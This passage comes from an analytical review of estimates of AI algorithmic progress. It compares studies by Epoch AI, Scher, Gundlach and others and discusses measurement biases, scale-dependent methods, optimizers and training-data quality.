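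Neither study isolates the effect of the biggest recent change in training, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On graduate-level science questions and two sets of competition mathematics, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to using around 10 times as much pretraining compute. They suggest that about half of the benefit came from the extra training, because the models improved even with their long reasoning turned off. The rest requires more compute for every answer. A one-time gain of this size raises the average rate over any period that includes it, but we can't infer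 the next year's gain from it.

The highest estimates come from the least-compute method. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) applied it to models from 2023 to 2025, scoring them by their average on ten benchmarks compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. Scher drew a separate line for every five points on that scale. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average, which Scher rounds to 60. Individual lines ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. After considering other studies, Scher estimates 20× a year overall, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

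This is a rate of catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Scher distinguishes it from progress at the frontier, where better software lets developers build models more capable than any before. Unlike leaders, followers can train on the leading model's outputs and know that the goal is achievable. A catch-up rate of 20× therefore doesn't mean that a leading laboratory's software makes its compute 20 times as effective each year.

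Rohin Shah, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, objected in the discussion of Scher's post that the result depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had probably used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient software. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah then withdrew that claim. Shah still considered the method unreliable and likely to overestimate progress, but agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up.

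### Later estimates and the range so far

The prices that users pay provide a partial cross-check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Algorithms account for about 3× a year when the comparison is limited to open models, where competition leaves less room for profit margins to change, and the effect of cheaper hardware is removed. But these prices reflect the cost of running models, not training them, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which uses more training compute for the same capability.

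After reviewing most of this evidence in February 2026, Anson Ho guessed that software progress is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The guess covers all training, including the later stages. It is an expert's judgement, and Ho says it might change from one day to the next.

In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gave a lower rate of 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×, by combining four earlier estimates. Half the weight is on the decline in running costs, because the paper is about how cheaply AI systems could do research. The other half is split among three estimates that cover no models released after 2023: the halving time for language models, the halving time for image classifiers, and a very low estimate of 2.6-fold in total over eleven years, which counts only improvements whose benefit does not grow with scale. The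 combined rate is the newest but contains no new measurement, and it is weak evidence that Ho's guess is too high. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) gives an even lower rate of about 1.6× a year, but it holds data and model size fixed and so leaves out much of what the other estimates count.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers | 1.7× | Not given |
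| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1× to 50× (across model families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Scher | Catch-up, overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Anson Ho | All training, overall judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
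| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates, half running costs | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

The estimates in these rows are not fully independent. Anson Ho is the first author of two of the studies and also made the 10× guess, and several of the newer estimates use Epoch AI's figures for training compute. An error in those figures would affect every estimate that uses them.

### Two models released a month apart

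xAI released Grok 4 about a month before OpenAI released GPT-5. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 took about five times less training compute. Treating that saving as one month of software progress gives a rate of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, per year.

Nothing that happened in the field during that month could justify such a number. OpenAI may already have had more efficient software than xAI, or one of the compute estimates may be wrong. The formula treats the whole difference as one month of progress and raises it to the twelfth power to get an annual rate. A threefold error in one compute estimate multiplies the annual rate by about 530,000 when the models are a month apart, by 3 when they are a year apart, and by 1.3 when they are four years apart.

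Other lines in Scher's analysis had the same problem. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, such as Grok 4, one line fell by a factor of more than $10^{16}$ a year. Taking the median across many lines limits the effect of these cases, but it can't remove a bias that affects most of the lines.

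The least-compute method has a bias of this kind because it selects the models with the lowest recorded compute. If an analyst records a model's compute as a tenth of its true value, that model is likely to become a record-setter and pull the line down. If the recorded value is too high, the model usually drops out of the line. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave an estimate of about 200× a year, partly because of incorrect database entries for two small models.

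### Missing and hidden compute

Many leading models have no compute estimate, so analysts have to leave them out. Scher's data, for example, did not include o1, which was probably the first model in Grok 3's performance tier and plausibly took less compute. Including it would have started that tier's trend line earlier and with less compute, making progress look slower. GPT-3.5 was missing for the same reason, so GPT-4 appears as the first model to pass four different thresholds, though weaker models had probably passed some of them already. Starting those trend lines with an unnecessarily large model makes later compute savings look bigger.

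Even a published compute figure often covers only pretraining. Scher thought that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of models in the data, but named Grok 4 as an exception, and heavy post-training has become more common. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. An analyst who leaves out part of a new model's compute attributes its effect to software progress.

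Suppose that at the end of a two-year record, hidden post-training accounts for half of all the compute used to train the newest models, while the oldest had almost none. Correcting for this halves the total compute saving over the two years, so an estimate of 10× a year drops to about 7×. That error is substantial, but lowering the estimate to 3× would require much more hidden compute.

Studies limited to pretraining miss the software progress in later stages, which is one reason to think that 3× a year is too low. The only annual figure for post-training that Anson Ho found is also 3×, which would bring the total to 9× a year. However, that figure is an informal estimate that Anthropic published without explaining its reasoning.

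The compute that a model uses to answer questions is also left out. Scher compared reasoning models at their highest effort setting with older models that answered immediately, so part of the measured saving in training compute came from using more compute per answer.

### Progress on the test and elsewhere

Training a model on problems that resemble a popular benchmark can raise its score without making it equally better at other work. Newer models have had more opportunity for this, and more benchmark questions have leaked into their training data. Both effects make software progress look too fast. The choice of benchmarks can have a similar effect. The index Scher used includes tasks in which a model operates software tools, and almost no one trained models for such tasks in early 2023, so older models look worse on the index than they did to the people who used them.

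Anson Ho lowers the estimate only slightly to account for developers targeting benchmarks, because some of the gains carry over to other tasks. Other evidence supports a larger adjustment for some tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* covers about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 and estimates an upper boundary, the highest score a developer could expect at each level of pretraining compute. Boundaries fitted to earlier models remained accurate for later ones on four of six tasks, to within two percentage points in the share of models they covered. The boundary for mathematics kept rising. If better software had cut the compute needed for every capability tenfold each year, the other boundaries should also have risen noticeably, unless scores were already near the maximum. A single annual rate may therefore average rapid progress in mathematics,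 where developers have made a special effort, with much slower progress elsewhere.

### Bigger budgets and better software

A more basic problem with fitting an equation is that developers differ in how good their software is on a given date, while Ho and colleagues' equation assumes they don't. In a regression across developers, Mertens and colleagues found differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for the same capability. These differences can bias the result, rather than just adding noise as random differences would, because developers decide how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their software is.

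Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out the direction of the bias. If the developers with the largest datasets also have the best engineers, their models do well for both reasons. The equation has no term for the engineers, so the whole advantage is attributed to the data and the benefit of scaling is overestimated. A year of software progress then looks equivalent to less scaling than it really was, so the estimated rate of progress is too low.

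Records of past models can also make software progress look faster than it is. A developer with excellent software may release a leading model without a huge dataset, while a rival with weaker software scales up to compensate. Scaling then looks less useful than it is. Shah's description of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 fits this pattern.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' records, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and unobserved software quality was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much software quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

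Experiments suggest that the real bias might be upward and very large. When researchers train models of different sizes with the same software, differences between developers cannot affect the result. These experiments put the data exponent $\beta$ at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' equation gives about 0.04. Because the estimated rate contains $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, a $\beta$ nine times too small could make progress look nine times too fast. If that applied to the whole estimate, it would fall from 2.7× a year to about 1.12×.

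Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, and it probably exaggerates the bias. The experiments included a floor $E$ in the loss, but Ho and colleagues set it to zero. If the floor makes up three quarters of a model's loss, more data can shrink only the remaining quarter, so a true exponent of 0.37 will look like about 0.09 in an equation without a floor. That would account for much of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04. Leaving out the floor also shrinks $\beta_{\text{year}}$ by the same proportion as $\beta$, so their ratio hardly changes. Ho and colleagues also found that including a floor made no practical difference to their halving times. Selection bias remains a serious problem, but the low exponent is not good evidence that the bias is ninefold.

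*A Rosetta Stone* and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker partly avoid the problem by measuring the benefit of compute within model families that share a training recipe. But their results then depend on two or three families, which may not be typical.

### What survives the objections

These errors have the least effect on comparisons across long periods. Epoch AI estimated software progress at 2× to 5× a year over the five years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, based on the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. Over five years, a threefold error in compute changes the annual rate by only about 25%. The comparison still depends on one benchmark, and some of gpt-oss-20b's performance may come from a larger model that helped train it.

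Scher's comparison of two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, covers a shorter period but keeps the developer the same. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and took roughly a tenth of the training compute, yet it scored higher when it reasoned before answering. Much of that advantage could have come from longer answers. But the two base models, before any post-training, were also close in ability, so reaching that level through pretraining alone also took much less compute than before.

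*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that three sources give halving times between 6 and 8 months: Ho and colleagues, *The Price of Progress*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed about 4× a year in 2025. The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models and Amodei's figure is a guess, though he can see a leading laboratory's internal results.

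The evidence makes it unlikely that software progress is close to zero, or that it is as fast as 60× a year at the frontier. About 3× a year is the best-supported figure for pretraining up to 2023. The rate for all training since then is probably higher, given the gains from reasoning models, but no one has measured it well, and 10× a year is a reasonable guess. Software has contributed more than compute only if its rate exceeds the growth of training compute, which is 5× a year. Every range in the table includes 5×, so we can't tell from records of past models which has contributed more.

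More release records would help, but they wouldn't show how GPT-4's methods would have performed with ten times as much compute, because they only cover what developers did with the compute they had. Researchers usually calculate software progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues note that this calculation gives wrong results when new methods work best at large scale. Finding out whether they do requires training models with both old and new methods at several scales.

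## Testing individual methods by experiment

An experiment can compare the same model with and without a given method, a comparison that release records lack. In an ablation, researchers take a complete training recipe, remove one component or swap it for an older version, and train again. The component's compute multiplier is the compute needed to reach a given target loss without it, divided by the compute needed with it.

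Gundlach and colleagues tested individual methods on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. Rotary encoding is a way of representing each token's position in the text. The model needed 44% more compute with the older sinusoidal encoding than with rotary encoding, a multiplier of 1.44.

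One ablation measures the multiplier at one scale. To find out whether the multiplier is the same at other scales, researchers train both versions at several sizes and check whether the two scaling curves have the same slope.

Each version also has to run with its own best hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning the learning rate alone made a widely copied GPT-3 recipe for a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. A useless new method could therefore appear to have a multiplier of 2 if its inventor tuned it but not that baseline. Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of two methods can cross late in a run, as the learning rate falls, so a comparison made halfway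 through may be wrong about which method is better.

### Single gains and combined gains

The ablations of Gundlach and colleagues gave these multipliers:

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling the numbers inside the network) before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
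| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (functions applied inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalization, RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

They then undid four kinds of improvement at once, everything in the table except the optimizer, to get a "retro" transformer close to the original 2017 design. The modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, while multiplying the individual gains predicts 3.55 times. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, while multiplying the individual gains predicts 21.7 times.

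They explain the shortfall by analogy with a Model T engine, which might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because the rest of the modern car was not built for it. Similarly, removing one component from a modern recipe measures what that component adds when all the others are in place. As in the earlier Shapley example, contributions measured this way can add up to more than the total gain.

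Part of the discrepancy comes from the method of measurement, though. The 1.33× comes from comparing fitted scaling curves. Comparing individual training curves gives 2.7× for the same change, which is much closer to 3.55×. For the modern transformer against the LSTM, however, comparing individual curves gives 5.9×, which is even further from the prediction.

### How the transformer's advantage grows

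To test for scale dependence, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. All of them read the same kind of web text, with 40 tokens for every parameter, and each architecture had its own search for the best learning rates. With the floor set at 1.9, they fitted

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Increasing compute tenfold therefore removes 14% of an LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of a modern transformer's.

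Because of that difference, an LSTM needs compute proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or $C^{1.39}$, to match a modern transformer trained with compute $C$. The transformer's multiplier is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, so it grows as $C^{0.39}$, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

The paper treats the improvements between the two transformers as independent of scale because their slopes are so similar. This is a reasonable approximation within the range of the experiments, but over seven orders of magnitude, even the difference between slopes of 0.089 and 0.093 would roughly double the modern version's advantage.

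The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers split compute, $C$, between model size and data. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the number of parameters grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the number of tokens only as $C^{0.27}$. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at similar rates. Following the older rule at large scale produces models that are too big and trained on too little data.

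Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this mistake from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, without training new models. The formula gives almost no difference at $10^{19}$ FLOP, a factor of 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, their figure for 2023 compute, and about 18 at $10^{24}$. The multiplier grows because the mistaken rule becomes less accurate as compute increases. No developer would still be following that rule at $10^{24}$, so the larger figures describe waste avoided rather than new progress.

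Extrapolated to 2023 compute, the gains over an LSTM are:

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by the 2020 rule | 352× | 72% |
| Correction of the 2020 rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements treated as independent of scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88% of the log gain. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 22,000× for about the same period, which is 6.5 times as large. Better data, tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the difference, or the extrapolation could be wrong. The total is not yet a firm measurement, because it more than halved between versions of the paper. Later articles repeat totals from older versions, and the conference abstract by Gundlach and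 colleagues still gives 6,930×.

At small scale, the measured gain of 7.9×, multiplied by other studies' estimates of 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for tokenizers, comes to about 76×. A developer working at that scale would have seen far less improvement than the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues estimate for the same period.

### The choice of reference model

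Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues quantify this for a developer who uses the same recipe every year with ever more compute. The recipe is a modern mixture-of-experts transformer, which splits parts of the network into "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. The models' compute multiplier grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2× relative to a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token.

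Both results follow from the slopes. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, a multiplier proportional to $C^{0.39}$ grows by a factor of $3.5^{0.39}$, or 1.63. When the comparison is with the dense transformer, the slopes are assumed to be equal, so extra compute leaves the multiplier unchanged. The developer has invented nothing in either case. The 63% is how much further an LSTM would fall behind each year, and it would drop to zero if compute stopped growing.

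The same problem affects comparisons between developers. If a laboratory has ten times a rival's compute and uses the same recipe, it has ten times the effective compute with transformers as the reference, but 24 times with LSTMs as the reference. The difference in loss between their models is the same in both cases. The transformer is the sensible reference for comparing developers today, because none of them is considering training a large LSTM.

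Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks that this effect explains most of the rapid progress that Ho and colleagues estimated. Developers switched to transformers once, then gained more from the switch each time they scaled up. A reply to the post disputes this on the grounds that the records after 2018 include models of many sizes from different years, so the equation should have found no progress if newer models were no better than older ones with the same compute. The reply is right in principle, but release dates and compute rose together in those records, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the equation assumed that software never changes the slope. Scale dependence could plausibly explain much of the 22,000-fold gain, but the experiments do not prove that it does.

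### Compute-dependent and compute-independent methods

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods into two groups. Compute-independent methods help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help little, or even do harm, until a developer has a lot of compute. From published results, the paper estimates multipliers for three methods it classifies as compute-dependent: 20 to 50 for the transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Its two main compute-independent methods, layer normalization and rotary encoding, have multipliers of about 1.7 each.

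In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), co-author Henry Josephson puts the compute-dependent share of all past gains at perhaps 99%. Measured in logarithms, the paper's estimates give a share of 86% to 89%. This is very close to the 88% from Gundlach and colleagues, but the agreement is weak support because the estimates come from separate papers with different tasks and baselines, and combining them assumes that the gains multiply.

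Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests by adding methods to a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They trained each variant for 50,000 steps at two sizes and compared how many steps it took to reach the baseline's final loss:

| Method added | Multiplier at about 50M parameters | Multiplier at about 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
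| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two methods hurt the smaller model and barely hurt the larger one, as expected of compute-dependent methods. But neither reached a multiplier above 1, so the experiment did not show that they eventually help as compute grows. The gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also nearly halved, from 3.48× to 1.80×, when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if the decline continued, these methods would soon provide no gain, which is hard to reconcile with how widely developers still use them.

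The multiplier of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model also conflicts with the paper's definition. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the baseline, and a method that reaches a lower loss than the baseline within the same number of steps should have a multiplier of at least 1. Sparse attention may therefore have helped more than the table indicates.

The combined gain is close to the product of the individual gains. For the smaller model, the last three gains multiply to 3.65, and the measured combined gain was 3.48. Sanderson and colleagues added each method to a plain model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues removed each one from a modern model. That difference may explain why the product was roughly right in the first study and far too high in the second.

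FlashAttention reorganises the work so that the chip spends less time moving data, without reducing the number of operations. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, but its compute multiplier was 1.00 because the multiplier doesn't count time saved this way.

### What the gains since 2018 consist of

Byrnes, who wrote the post quickly and disclaims expertise, uses five categories of progress:

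- **Core learning methods**, such as architectures and optimizers. Apart from the transformer itself and the correction of the 2020 rule, Byrnes guesses that these have gained less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- **Methods that make long inputs practical**, mainly by reducing the memory they need. Byrnes considers these important but could not find a way to quantify them.
- **Optimizations for particular hardware**, such as FlashAttention. They save time and money, but they have a ceiling, because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy.
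- **Better data**, including text that stronger models generate.
- **New kinds of training and use**, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Byrnes does not think efficiency can capture.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a recent open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, core methods for 5, hardware optimizations for 2.5 and better data for 8. These are guesses that multiply to the right total, so they show only that this breakdown is possible. Of the four, only core methods and better data reduce the FLOP count, and together they come to 40× over seven years, or 1.7× a year. That is well below most estimates for larger models, as we would expect if many improvements work best at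 scale.

Some replies to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued that Byrnes had underestimated the contribution of core methods. One commenter pointed out that Hans Gundlach and colleagues had tested about six innovations, while the published recipes of DeepSeek and Kimi, two series of Chinese models, contain many others, including finer-grained mixtures of experts, compressed attention and the Muon optimizer. Gundlach answered that his team's paper set out to explain progress up to mid-2023, so these later methods were outside its scope. Byrnes raised the estimate for core methods from 3–5× to 10×.

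The same commenter thought that Byrnes had overestimated hardware optimizations. Large training runs used 30% of their chips' theoretical capacity in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in later examples, which is less than a twofold increase. Engineers have had to work hard just to keep larger clusters from becoming less efficient, and outside analysts attribute the result to compute.

### Extrapolation and the tuning of LSTMs

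The largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used around $10^{17}$ FLOP, but their 2023 figure is for compute about 100,000 times greater. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho finds scale dependence persuasive but objects to extrapolating so far, because the strength of that dependence might itself change with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the scaling exponents. They made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP at its measured value. The total gain then ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or from 62% to 105% of Ho and colleagues' 22,000× on a log scale. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout this range. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that a few changes accounted for most of the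 gain than to any particular total.

The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, so poor tuning of the LSTMs is a bigger concern than noise in the fit. If the LSTMs' settings got further from the best ones as the models grew, their curve would look too flat and the transformer's advantage would appear to grow too fast. In the researchers' tests, LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one at every size, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But working out how best to scale transformers took years, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. The researchers acknowledge that better settings could change the slopes.

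Real training runs from 2017 offer a rough check at larger scale. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that the first transformer matched the best earlier English-to-French translation model with $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP instead of $7.7 \times 10^{19}$, a multiplier of 23. At that scale, the fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply an advantage of about 90× over an LSTM. The two figures needn't agree, because translation is a different task and the earlier translation models were more refined than a plain LSTM. The 23× advantage is still well above what the small experiments found at $10^{15}$ FLOP, which supports scale dependence, but its shortfall from 90× gives some reason to suspect that the extrapolation is too steep.

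Scale dependence also can't explain all the progress since. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely cause.

### Mixtures of experts and new optimizers

Newer studies suggest that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a constant 2×, a figure they took from earlier studies. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a scaling law in which the advantage grows with compute, and predicts that it can exceed 7× at $10^{22}$ FLOP if about 3% of the model is active for each token. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also found that the gap widens with model size and training budget. In its article *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*,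 the research organisation Forethought interprets their results as a 20-fold gain at only $10^{20}$ FLOP, which is much larger than the gain *Towards Greater Leverage* predicts at 100 times as much compute.

If they are right, Gundlach and colleagues understated how much progress depends on scale. In their example of zero growth against a dense transformer, the multiplier would instead rise as the developer scaled up the same recipe. But the practical benefit is smaller than one would estimate from the FLOP count alone. A mixture-of-experts model must keep all its experts in memory, and Sanderson and colleagues point out that spreading them over many chips requires fast connections, which small developers may lack.

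The evidence on optimizers is less consistent. The commenter on Byrnes's post credited Muon with about 2×, and *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer reaches a given loss with 48–52% of the compute that AdamW needs, with slightly larger gains in larger models. Wen and colleagues found much smaller gains when they tuned eleven optimizers separately and trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best optimizers had a multiplier over AdamW of up to 1.4 in the smallest models but only about 1.1 in the largest. Their comparison deserves more weight because it was tuned more carefully, and it suggests that the multiplier from better optimizers shrinks with scale.

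A later design may have reversed that decline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tested a version of Muon that keeps the size of the weight matrices fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, it was 20–30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grew with longer training. It also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but that comparison used settings chosen by hand.

The result also depends on whether we count operations or hours. In the small models of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every main comparison with equal amounts of data. But AdamW won on language when they were compared by training time, because the basic version of Muon spent over half of that time on its own calculations. Wen and colleagues cite work that reduces this overhead to under 10%, so better engineering could change this result.

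None of these optimizers gives a gain close to the transformer's. A few multipliers of 1.1 to 1.3 would not change the conclusion that a few large changes dominate. Mixtures of experts could be another large change.

### Developers who cannot test at scale

Suppose a new method has a multiplier of 0.8 at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and that the multiplier grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.2}$. The method breaks even at about $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, and its multiplier reaches 8 at $10^{23}$ FLOP. A team with only enough compute to test at $10^{18}$ FLOP would find that the method makes models worse and would probably drop it.

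Testing at several smaller scales might show that the method is still worth pursuing. At $10^{16}$, $10^{17}$ and $10^{18}$ FLOP, the same method has multipliers of 0.32, 0.50 and 0.80. All three are below 1, but they rise steadily with scale. A developer without much compute should therefore judge a method by its trend as well as by whether its multiplier exceeds 1. Such tests can take little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017.

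Small trends are easy to misread, though. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) used a single low-end chip to test a change to how Muon handles weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. In the smallest model, the change had a multiplier of 1.52 when both versions shared settings, but only 1.03 when each was tuned separately. The remaining advantage grew by about 40% as the active part of the model grew eightfold, so the change might be valuable at large scale. But the larger sizes had only one run per setting, and some of the best settings lay outside the range tested. Settings predicted from the two smallest models were also wrong for the third, which made results worse by up to 40% of the advantage Xin was trying to measure.

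Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer who relies on small tests will adopt some methods that fail at large scale and reject some that would have worked.

Researchers disagree about how large a test has to be. According to Josephson, Tom Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer runs worldwide are close to frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most independent researchers can get. Both could be right, since a laboratory may not need frontier-sized runs to find scale-dependent methods but may still need more compute than a small team has.

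Even large laboratories can miss an error that only big runs expose. An error in the 2020 rule for splitting compute went uncorrected for two years. Byrnes suggests this was partly because the error did little harm until models became very large, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs.

Small teams have a better chance of finding methods that work at every scale, because a test with little compute is enough to show their benefit. But a laboratory with more compute can test more of these methods, as Sanderson and colleagues note.

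A small team can also use a scale-dependent method that it didn't discover. Once someone else publishes a large-scale test, the team needs only enough compute to benefit from the method, not enough to search for it. If nobody publishes one, the team has to wait until its own budget can buy enough compute for the benefit to show. At the 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI estimates, a team with a fixed budget would wait almost six years for ten times as much compute. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods get easier to find as compute grows, because a large enough advantage is obvious even in a poor implementation.

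## Separating better training data from better model methods

In the experiments on individual methods, researchers changed the model and kept the text the same. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, so their tests could not measure gains from better data. To measure those gains, researchers have to change the text and keep the methods fixed. They also need a measure other than loss, which is misleading when the text changes.

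### Why loss cannot compare datasets

A model's loss depends on how predictable the text is as well as how good the model is. Suppose one model trains on web pages full of repeated menus and advertisements, and reaches a loss of 2.0 on unseen pages of the same kind. Another trains on textbooks and reaches 2.5 on unseen textbooks. The first model has the lower loss but may know much less. For this reason, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) rejects training loss as a way to compare datasets. It also notes that each dataset has its own scaling slope and loss floor.

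Testing every model on the same text removes the difference in difficulty, but it favours whichever dataset most resembles that text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They measured loss on about twenty kinds of text, including patents, emails and film subtitles, and fitted a scaling law for each pairing of dataset and kind of text. When they ranked the 14 filtered datasets by the constants in those laws, the average correlation between rankings from different kinds of text was only 0.3 to 0.5.

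Researchers therefore compare datasets by how well the resulting models do on downstream tests, such as question-answering benchmarks. They train models with the same recipe on each dataset at several compute budgets, then plot score against compute. The horizontal distance between two datasets' curves gives the compute multiplier.

These tests have their own bias, which *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* measures. A team at Apple built a filter called BETR that keeps the web pages most similar to a benchmark's practice questions. Across ten benchmarks, BETR's multiplier over the unfiltered pool averaged 4.7, ranging from 1.8 on WinoGrande (a test of what pronouns refer to) to 10.4 on ARC-Easy (school science questions).

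Choosing data for one test can also make a model worse at others. On MMLU, models trained on pages chosen to match that test scored 53%, while models trained on pages chosen to match WinoGrande scored 28%, just above the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on pages chosen to match all ten benchmarks came first on those ten but third on 39 others, behind a model trained on data from an ordinary quality filter. So a data multiplier always depends on the tests used to measure it, even more than an architecture multiplier does.

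### Millidge's case for data

Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress. In Millidge's view, few methods from the preceding years had a large effect. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and post-training, and both depend heavily on data. Smaller improvements, such as the Muon optimizer and finer-grained mixtures of experts, mattered far less than the change from almost uncurated web pages to text that developers select or generate for the tasks they want models to do.

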